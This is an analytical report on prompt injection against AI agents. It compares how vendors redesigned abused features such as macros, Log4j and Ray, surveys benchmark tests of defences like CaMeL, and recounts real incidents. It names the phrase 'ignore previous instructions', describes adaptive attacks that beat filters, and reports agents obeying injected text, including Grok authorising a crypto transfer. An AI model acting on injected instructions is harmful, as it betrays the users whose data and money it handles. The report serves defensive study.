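Vendors were calling abused features intended behaviour long before agents existed. Examples include Office macros, Office's data-exchange protocol, a lookup function in the logging library Log4j, and the job interface of Ray, a framework for distributed computing. The makers built all four on purpose and eventually changed them after attackers used them, though the change to Ray is still unfinished.

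These well-known examples give some evidence of who redesigns an abused feature and what delays the change. Like the disclosure cases, they can't show how often makers redesign such features.

### Office macros

A macro is a small program stored inside a document, for example to reformat a monthly spreadsheet. Virus writers were exploiting macros by the mid-1990s. For years Microsoft's main protection was a warning that the user could dismiss with a click, and attackers could use the document's text to persuade the user to do so. In about 2016, Microsoft reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office used macros. The figure is based on detections rather than successful infections, but it suggests that the warnings had not deterred attackers.

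In 2022, Microsoft removed the click that enabled macros in Office files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that attackers commonly use macros to install malware and ransomware. This was just as true in 2016. Office decides what to block using Windows' record of where a file came from, so the decision doesn't depend on anything the document's author wrote. Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* describes the same block as standard on that restricted edition of Windows, released in 2017, so Microsoft had probably built the safer default years before applying it generally.

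Windows Central's *These 5 Microsoft Office apps will now have internet macros blocked by default* reported that Microsoft planned to preview the change in early April 2022. Microsoft later paused the rollout and restarted it on 27 July, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default, for real*. During the pause, it rewrote its instructions in response to customer feedback to cover cases such as files on a company's network share. Office Watch's *Good changes coming to Office macro protections* adds that the rollout lasted into early 2023 and covered only Windows. Sophos, a security company, welcomed this "small step" and said the wait for it had lasted more than 20 years.

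### Dynamic Data Exchange

Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) lets an Office document pull in data from another program, such as figures from a spreadsheet. A document could also use DDE to start a program without a macro. When researchers reported this in 2017, Microsoft called it a feature, not a security issue, because Office showed warnings first. Attackers then began using the technique more widely.

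Microsoft first responded publicly with an advisory, which BornCity's *Microsoft Security Advisory (December 12, 2017)* (2017) dates to 8 November. In it, Microsoft (2017) urged users to review their security settings and explained how to stop linked data from updating automatically. On 12 December, Microsoft (2017) released an update that disabled DDE in all supported editions of Word. In January 2018, an Excel update let users choose how DDE behaved.

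Turning DDE off caused little disruption. According to Office Watch's *DDE is finally dead ... what took Microsoft so long?*, a newer method had replaced it many years earlier and most users would notice no difference. Administrators who still needed it could turn it back on. The same article complains that attackers had been using DDE for years, so counting from the 2017 report understates how long Microsoft took to act.

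Microsoft called the Word update a "defense-in-depth measure", meaning an extra layer of protection. This let Microsoft change the design without admitting that the feature had been a vulnerability.

### Log4j

Log4j is a free library that programs written in Java use to keep logs. A website might use it to record the name each visitor types. It also had a documented function called message lookup, which replaced certain expressions in a log message with other information. One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java service that finds things by name, including on other servers. An attack took four steps:

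1. The attacker typed a lookup expression, naming a server they controlled, into a field that the website logged.
2. The website passed the text to Log4j as an ordinary message.
3. Log4j carried out the lookup and contacted the attacker's server.
4. The server supplied code, and the website's computer ran it.

The mechanism is close to prompt injection, since text that a program should only have recorded became an instruction.

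The maintainers, who work under the Apache Software Foundation, changed the function rather than defending it. *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), the public notice of 10 December, rated the flaw critical and explained that version 2.15.0 turned off the dangerous behaviour by default. SecurityWeek dates that version to 6 December. Users of some earlier versions could already turn the behaviour off with a setting, but they had to know that they needed to.

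Apache acknowledged that its first Log4j fix was incomplete in certain non-default configurations. Version 2.16.0, available by 14 December, removed message lookups and disabled JNDI by default, according to The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j from orbit* (2021). Apache said in its release announcement that removing message lookups was not required to fix the original flaw. The team had decided that leaving JNDI on by default was "an undue risk for our users".

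### Ray

Ray spreads heavy computing, such as training an AI model, across a group of machines called a cluster. Its job interface runs the code it receives. By default, it used to accept code from anyone who could reach it over the network, without a password or other credential.

The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported the missing authentication to Ray's maker, Anyscale, on 28 August 2023. At about the same time, a researcher named Bryce Bearchell sent two reports through a bug bounty platform, which closed them because Anyscale considered the behaviour to be by design. In November the flaw received the ID CVE-2023-48022. Two days later, in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale denied that the missing authentication was "a vulnerability, or even a bug".

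Anyscale reasonably argued that Ray exists to run its users' code, so customers should keep outsiders off the network around it, and that a built-in login might make them careless about doing so. The company still promised to add authentication in a future release.

According to MITRE's *ShadowRay*, attackers were already targeting Ray users in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals in a first campaign that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reports that most tools that scan software for known flaws did not flag this one because its record was marked "disputed". MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) also links the flaw's absence from scans to the dispute. Anyscale expected customers to protect themselves, but its objection to the record made them less likely to learn that they needed to.

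*Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* describes the tool Anyscale offered in March 2024, in response to the attacks, for checking whether outsiders could reach a cluster. Anyscale did not change Ray's default, although the clusters it hosted for customers already had authentication turned on.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported on 18 November 2025 that a second wave of attackers was taking over clusters to mine cryptocurrency, using Ray's own scheduling functions to spread from machine to machine. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes decoys set up to attract attackers and does not show how many servers were compromised, but it is still good evidence that a warning in the manual had not kept Ray on trusted networks.

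Three days later, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced a check that rejects any request without the cluster's secret token. The second wave probably didn't prompt the check, since three days is very little time to build it. It shipped on 26 November in version 2.52.0, but users had to turn it on.

VulnCheck assigned a second ID the same day because Ray's new token authentication was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled By Default Insecure Configuration* scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The ID was withdrawn six days later. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) says VulnCheck did so at MITRE's request, because the ID overlapped with the 2023 record and did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". The second reason is hard to reconcile with the CVE rule on insecure defaults, because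 it lets a vendor decide whether a default is insecure by saying where its product should be used.

Another flaw exposed a weakness in the trusted-network argument. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed CVE-2025-62593 as exploited. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that a malicious web page could make a developer's browser send commands to Ray on the same laptop. The attacker did not need to enter the trusted network, because the browser was already inside it and passed on the request. Ray 2.52.0 had already fixed the flaw, but the token check was still optional when Saglam wrote.

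The default began to change with version 2.59, which pepy.tech's *ray* dates to 2 October 2026. According to Ray's documentation, this version turns the check on by default for local clusters. A cluster started from the command line with no token available still runs unprotected, with a warning. Version 2.61 will extend the requirement to every cluster unless the user opts out, but at the end of November the newest release on PyPI, the Python package index, was 2.60.1. The multi-machine clusters that attackers spread through are therefore still open by default. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), last modified on 24 October 2026, still marks the original flaw as disputed.

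### What decided the speed

| | Office macros | DDE in Word | Log4j lookups | Ray's job interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Macro viruses in the 1990s | Researchers' report in 2017 | Report by early December 2021 | Bishop Fox's report, August 2023 |
| First answer | Warn the user | It is a feature, and users get a warning | It is a critical flaw | It is by design, for trusted networks |
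| Likely reason for the change | Years of malware and ransomware | Wider attacks in late 2017 | The report, then an incomplete first fix | Attacks from September 2023 |
| Who changed the design | Microsoft | Microsoft | Apache's maintainers | Anyscale and the Ray project |
| Default before | Macros run after a click | On, with a warning | On | No authentication |
| Default after | Blocked in files from the internet | Off | Message lookups removed, JNDI off | Token for local clusters, with others to follow |
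| Time to the new default | More than 20 years | Months | Days | 37 months for local clusters |

In all four cases, the party that controlled the default made the change. Customers could have protected themselves beforehand, for example by using the Log4j setting or running Ray inside a closed network, but too few did. For agents, this is a reason not to leave the problem to deployers and users whenever a vendor could ship a safer default.

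How quickly a feature is redesigned may depend on how many honest users would lose something. The amount of abuse does not explain it, since macros dominated attacks on Office in about 2016 and Microsoft still took another six years to block them. Few people needed DDE or lookups in log messages, but many businesses relied on macros, and Ray's last step can stop a working cluster until every machine and client has the same token. This is only a conjecture from four cases that differ in other ways. For example, Log4j's maintainers had no paying customers to placate, and the flaw was severe enough that they had to respond quickly.

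A vendor's first response was a poor guide to whether it would change the product. Microsoft called DDE a feature but disabled it in Word within months, and Anyscale said the missing control in Ray was not a bug but is now adding it. Neither company had to reclassify the behaviour first. Someone who wants an agent redesigned may therefore not need to convince the vendor that the agent's behaviour is a vulnerability, although Ray shows that customers can be left uninformed for years if the vendor isn't convinced.

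### Where the comparison with agents fails

Word's main function doesn't depend on DDE, and Log4j's doesn't depend on lookups. Some parts of agent products can also be removed, such as the MCP launcher in a hosted product that doesn't need to start local programs. But a mail assistant that can't act on what it reads in messages has lost most of its purpose. Log4j's flaw is the most like prompt injection, but its remedy is the least useful for agents, because the maintainers made the library stop interpreting messages, which a language model has to do.

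Ray comes closer, since people install it to run submitted code. Anyscale therefore kept the function but began checking for a token, which blocks outsiders who lack one. Such a check would not help the mail assistant, which is already logged in as the user when it reads the stranger's request. A hijacked coding agent could also pass the check in Ray. According to the project's development documentation, all of a user's processes on one machine read the token from the same file, and these would normally include the agent.

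The macro block offers the most to copy. It relies on a record of where a file came from, which the file's author can't easily change, and it limits what the file can do without stopping anyone from reading it. A mail system can often tell that a message came from outside the company without relying on the model. The assistant could then summarise the message and draft a reply, but leave any attachment for the user to approve. This resembles Willison and Bista's rule on dropping privileges. The restriction would probably disrupt more work than it did in Office, because many of the macros a business depends on come from its own staff, while much of the work in an inbox comes from outsiders.

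## Controlled tests of safer agent designs

The macro block suggests letting a mail assistant read strangers' messages but not act freely on them. Researchers have built agents on this principle and measured how many attacks the agents stop and how much work they still finish. These results matter to anyone asking a vendor for a redesign. They may also matter in court, because many US claimants must show a reasonable alternative design.

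### How AgentDojo keeps score

Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The benchmark also plants text where the agent will read it, to try to make the agent carry out an attacker's goal, such as moving money to the attacker's account.

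The first version has 97 ordinary tasks. Pairing each one with every attacker's goal in the same setting gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 attacked cases. The benchmark produces three scores:

- benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
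- attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal comes about

Ordinary code calculates the scores by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

A low attack success rate means little without the utility scores, because an agent that does nothing also has an attack success rate of zero. In 2024, the weaker models were often harder to hijack, probably because they weren't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task.

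### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

AgentDojo comes with attack texts written in advance. Its designers warned that it is easy to build a defence against any single attack, and wanted others to add attacks that adapt to the defence being tested.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much attackers gain by adapting their injections to a defence. A second model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only feedback on how often each version worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every standard attack, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. With another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Ma and colleagues also cite work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and plenty of computing power raised success rates above 90% against many published defences.

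Training a model to resist injections has the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, until testers wrote new attacks for it. According to Weights & Biases, the new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. That model is old, but it is still true that resisting known attacks doesn't show that a model will resist new ones.

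How precisely the user words a request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left open. The most open tasks named no action at all, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. With no defence, attacks on these tasks succeeded 87.5% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds. An injected instruction can look like another item on the list, so a filter has nothing unusual to detect. The mail assistant's instruction, "Deal with whatever you can", is one of these most open requests.

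### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Some designs don't depend on recognising an attack. The best known is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It develops Willison's 2023 dual LLM idea, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The example comes from Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. CaMeL would handle it roughly as follows:

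1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the calendar, tidies up the entries and mails them to John Doe. It never sees the calendar.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the calendar entries under a name that the program can use without showing the planning model what they contain.
3. A second model, with no tools, tidies up the entries. If one of them contains an injection, this model may obey it, but all it can do is return text.
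4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries this record over to anything made from the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the tool and its inputs, then allow or deny the call and give a reason.

This gives the user two protections. Because the program exists before the agent reads anything, injected text can't add an action to it. The policies stop a planned action from using the wrong data, such as sending a private file to someone who has no right to it. Neither protects the wording of the email, so an injection in the calendar could still change what John Doe reads.

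### What CaMeL costs

Researchers often test the fixed program with the policies switched off. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) did this with five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents, using a version with 949 attacked cases. Giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%.

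The clearest measurement of how much CaMeL reduces task completion comes from a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which implies a loss of about 27 points for the other three. Most failures happened because the agent wrote its program before seeing any data and later needed a step that the program lacked. Stronger models seem to foresee more of these steps, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

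CaMeL completes even fewer tasks when its policies are switched on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. The models completed 32 and 34 of their 48 runs without policies, and 18 each with them. Sixteen tasks is a small sample with wide margins of error, but the drop is large and appears in both models.

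CaMeL is also slow and expensive to run. *ToolFence* (2026) reports an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without any defence. That thirteenfold delay would annoy someone waiting for a result, but it might not matter for an assistant that sorts mail overnight. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens (fragments of text) and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. Model providers usually charge by the token, so the bill would nearly triple.

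Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking lose the most performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. The planning model has to prepare for every window that might appear, so its programs averaged 41 tool calls, against about 5 in AgentDojo. Policies are also hard to write for these agents, because software can check an action like "send this file to this address", but a click at some point on the screen could do almost anything.

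### Cheaper successors

Several newer designs are less strict than CaMeL so that agents can complete more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares its design with CaMeL and with Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request.

| Design | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

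On these figures, accepting four successful attacks doubles the number of completed tasks. The comparison probably favours the newer design, since a rival team adapted CaMeL to run in its own set-up and CaMeL is sensitive to set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns, because CaMeL's planning model writes code to handle results it hasn't seen.

Ma and colleagues found much the same pattern, though they too have a stake, because the ten defences they tested include their own, ROPE. In their tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced task completion the most on four of five models. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 points, but 7.7% of adapted attacks got past it on GPT-4o-mini.

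Garby and colleagues recover the lost tasks in another way. Their agent first practises on a simulated bank. Its program can also mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance, such as the contents of a bill the user wants paid. The agent completed about 65–75% of the banking tasks, roughly twice as many as CaMeL with policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from can't distinguish a forged bill from a genuine one that arrives by the same route, the same limit that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved for forged approvals.

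The delays have shrunk too. *ToolFence* reports taking 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and *TraceGrant* (2026) reports 1.32 times the time and 1.37 times the tokens. *Kairos* uses 17.7% more tokens when there is no attack. The designers took these measurements themselves, on different models, so the results can't be used to rank the designs. But they make it hard to argue that a check outside the model must be prohibitively slow.

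### Patterns and a rule of thumb

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that builders can use without adopting all of CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, but users get only what is on the list |
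| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misfiled |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools, and another reads the untrusted text | Distort the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Distort the data that passes through the program |
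| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Plant instructions in the data that the model still reads |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
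- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta beyond data theft. In Meta's example of an email agent, the agent could read only mail from trusted senders, work without private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Meta supports the rule with worked examples rather than measurements, so the evidence that it works comes mostly from tests of stricter designs.

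### The mail assistant, redesigned

The third option suits the mail assistant best, since its user wants it to read strangers' mail and use private files. Combined with a program written in advance, it would change the handling of the stranger's message like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's instruction to deal with the new mail. It writes a program that sorts each message into one of a few kinds and has a branch for each. The branch for document requests finds the document, drafts a reply and sends it.
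2. The reading model, which has no tools, opens the stranger's message. It returns the kind of message, a description of the contract and the outside address.
3. The interpreter finds the contract. It records that the file is private and that the address came from an unknown sender.
4. Before the assistant sends anything, a policy compares the address with the list of people who already have access to the contract. The stranger isn't on the list, so the policy denies the call.
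5. The assistant saves the reply as a draft and shows the user the document, the address and where the address came from.

The program written in advance would not have prevented the theft of the contract. The user wanted document requests answered, so the program needed a branch for them, and the stranger only had to send a message that the program would sort into that branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The policy in step 4 stops the theft, but it depends on an access list that somebody keeps up to date. The firm has no list of everyone who may ask for a contract, but most file systems record who can open one, so the agent can ask before sending it to anyone not on that record.

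| Request | What the redesigned assistant does |
|---|---|
| The user wants a summary of the new mail | Writes it, with links and remote images disabled so that they can't carry data out |
| The user wants today's schedule sent to a named colleague | Sends it, because the user chose the recipient |
| A colleague with access to the contract wants a copy | Sends it, if the mail system can verify the sender |
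| A business partner without access wants the contract | Saves a draft for approval |
| A stranger wants the contract | Saves a draft for approval, with a warning about the address |
| A message asks the assistant to delete other mail | Refuses, because the program has no such step |
| The user says to do whatever Anna's email asks | Lists Anna's requests and asks the user which to carry out |

The assistant keeps most of its usefulness, though an attacker who took over the colleague's account could still get the contract. The honest partner has to wait for the user.

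The last row is the hardest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant will very rarely need outside text to choose its actions, so planning first should have little downside. That is plausible for "tell my collaborators I'm on holiday" but much less so for "deal with whatever you can". Garby and colleagues found that when a banking task required CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. With the policies off, whoever wrote the file could then choose any action. A builder of the mail assistant would need to limit which branches the planning model may write.

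### When people click through

The redesign replaces two rows of that table with approval prompts, which protect the contract only if the user reads them. If a user approves 90% of prompts without reading them, a stranger's attack that reaches a prompt has a 90% chance of succeeding.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta warns that users may blindly confirm a warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, worries in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that approval prompts "create the illusion of oversight". None of the three quantifies the risk. The nearest precedent is the warning on Office macros, which did little to deter attackers.

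The banking reruns give a rough idea of how often a strict policy could prompt the user. With its policies on, CaMeL failed 14 of the 32 runs it otherwise completed with one model, and 16 of 34 with the other. If it had asked the user instead of failing, it would have interrupted about 45% of those runs. Few people would read a warning carefully if it appeared on nearly half of their tasks. Payments are more sensitive than most mail, so an email product might ask less often.

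This supports using policies to settle the easy cases and prompting the user only about the rest. A design like CaMeL can also write more useful prompts because it tracks where each value came from. A user can judge "Send this contract to an address found in a stranger's message?" more easily than "Allow the assistant to send mail?" But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful user can miss data an attacker has hidden in invisible characters, and that checking an email is much harder through a voice interface than on a desktop.

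### Better models in the old design

A vendor could avoid all these drawbacks if its model ignored injections, and models have improved. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, and 1.5% of them succeeded against Fable 5. When a benchmark is this easy for the model, a safer design can improve the results by almost nothing. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's strength.

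Some attacks still succeed in tougher tests. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people made 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), reports that adapted attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

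Rates this low would satisfy many users, but at 0.5%, one message to each of 10,000 assistants would still hijack about 50.

A model's score on attack tests also doesn't carry over from one product to another. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The maker of a mail assistant would therefore have to test its own product, with attacks written for it, rather than rely on the model's coding score.

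### What the laboratory leaves out

The experiments show that a safer design exists for many tasks, but a deployed product differs from the test in ways that could make it safer or more dangerous.

Someone has to write the policies, and in AgentDojo researchers do this for a few dozen known tools. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that covering only 24 sensitive actions meant classifying 149 input fields and using 141 tests. The first audit still found 18 problems, including missing limits on where data could go. A deployer who connects a new tool through MCP would have to repeat some of this work, and the tool's maker may not have documented what the tool returns.

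Products also combine agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent fetched the data, which contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request and sent the data to the attacker as well. Passing instructions and data through separate channels stopped every such attack but lowered the share of completed tasks by about another 3 points. This defence works only if every agent uses the same protocol, which is harder to arrange when different companies supply the agents.

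The scoring is imperfect. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a successor to CaMeL blocked every injection but one. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted, then quoted its reviews, one of which recommended a different hotel. AgentDojo counted the quotation as a successful attack. So a few of the failures in these tables harmed nobody. The scoring might also miss a summary that misled its reader.

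Finally, the guarantee applies to the design, but the code that implements it can contain errors. Garby and colleagues studied CaMeL's interpreter, which had already done well on the benchmark, and found that it sometimes failed to track untrusted data. For example, it treated such data as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text.

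## Attacks observed on agents in use

Researchers wrote the attacks in those experiments. Attacks on agents in real use matter because a maker could more easily claim surprise if nobody had tried anything similar outside a laboratory. Reports of these attacks often don't distinguish between injected text on a web page or in a file, attempts that reached an agent, and losses that followed. There is plenty of evidence of injected text, some of attempts that reached an agent, and very little of losses.

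### Injected text on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then grouped the matches and reviewed them, partly by hand. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The rest came to 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

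| What the injected text was for | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, usually by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Stopping the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets | 13 |

Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

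The share of injections that counts as malicious depends heavily on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and theft as offensive, which covers up to 68% of the injections. But website operators had placed 78% of all the injections on their own sites, and the main targets were programs that collect web content in bulk. Telling such a program to return random numbers is very different from theft. If only theft (13 cases) and attempts to run harmful commands (157 cases) count, the share is about 1%. Injections promoting a job candidate, as in David C's CV example, appeared 48 times.

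The count is a minimum because it misses injected text that is unusually worded, in most other languages, behind a login or shown only to agents. It also can't cover private inboxes, which the mail assistant reads.

Google scanned the same archive for known phrases, then with its Gemini model, and finally with human reviewers. The number of pages it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It found few attempts to steal data, and those were crude. Attackers did not yet seem to be using the methods researchers had published in 2025.

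*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases of prompt injection, including instructions to delete a database and text meant to make an agent buy a subscription. In the team's data, 28.6% of the injections were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data, but the team does not give the sample size. It rates severity by the action requested, because it can rarely see whether an attack worked. One scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injections meant to get it past an AI ad reviewer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad reviewer.

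Smaller collections of cases suggest that criminals are at least experimenting with prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found injections aimed at fraud, destroying data and stealing keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that another company, Zscaler, found. One used a page disguised as software documentation to run a payment scam.

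According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that identical wording on several sites pointed to organised tooling. Organised tooling is possible, but ordinary site owners also copy from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and most of those cases were unrelated to crime.

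### Attempts that reached an assistant

Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing 100 of the real injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models reading plain text. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. These models had no tools to misuse, and most of the injections were crude, so the low average offers little reassurance to the maker of an agent that a determined attacker has targeted.

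Microsoft (2026) examined links sent by email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to influence an AI assistant's memory. Many assistants let a web link fill in the user's first message, and the companies used this feature in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A user who clicked one asked for a summary but also unknowingly told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, which could affect its later advice.

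This closely resembles the coupon problem, because links that fill in a message and memories that last between conversations are useful, legitimate functions. All the senders were real businesses, and free software helped websites add the buttons. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour.

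Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, which implies roughly 0.2% in March. Detections of short malicious texts stayed about the same. Check Point Research's parent company sells products that detect such attacks.

The rise, which may be real, is weak evidence about indirect injection. Check Point Research infers the connection from the prompts' length, because web pages and documents fetched by agents tend to be long. The chapter on these attacks does not give the number of prompts or the detector's error rate. Google found that most of the suspicious text in a simple search was educational material about prompt injection, which might also set off a detector when an agent reads it. A detection also does not show whether an agent obeyed the suspicious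 text.

People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat these figures. In its summary of 14 July, Check Point Research wrote that the pattern "suggests" indirect injection was becoming more relevant. By August, SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) described a fivefold rise in detections of indirect injection itself. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, changed Microsoft's 50 prompts from 31 companies to "over 50 companies".

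### Two incidents with a confirmed victim

Cline makes a coding agent that developers can install from npm, a public registry of software packages. Cline has confirmed that on 17 February 2026 someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of its command-line tool. According to the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent.

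The token leaked through another agent, which Cline had used to sort issues reported on GitHub. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to instructions in the title of one issue. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had published the weakness on 9 February after getting no response from the company. *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* adds that Cline had removed the sorting agent but not cancelled the token.

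The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one person or an automated system can download a package repeatedly. Cline reported no access to users' data and no malicious code. The harm was therefore modest, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute something much worse. According to The Hacker News (2026), Cline cancelled the token and changed how it publishes to npm.

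The other incident involved Bankrbot, an automated trading agent that people use through the social network X. In May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code that led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to authorise a transfer, which Bankrbot carried out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the 3 billion tokens taken at $150,000 to $200,000.

According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok had a wallet because Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it. A spokesman using the name 0xDeployer said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's staff do. The wallet held a digital membership token that, according to CryptoSlate, had expanded what it could transfer. Nobody had to steal the wallet's private key, because Bankrbot was built to act on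 public messages.

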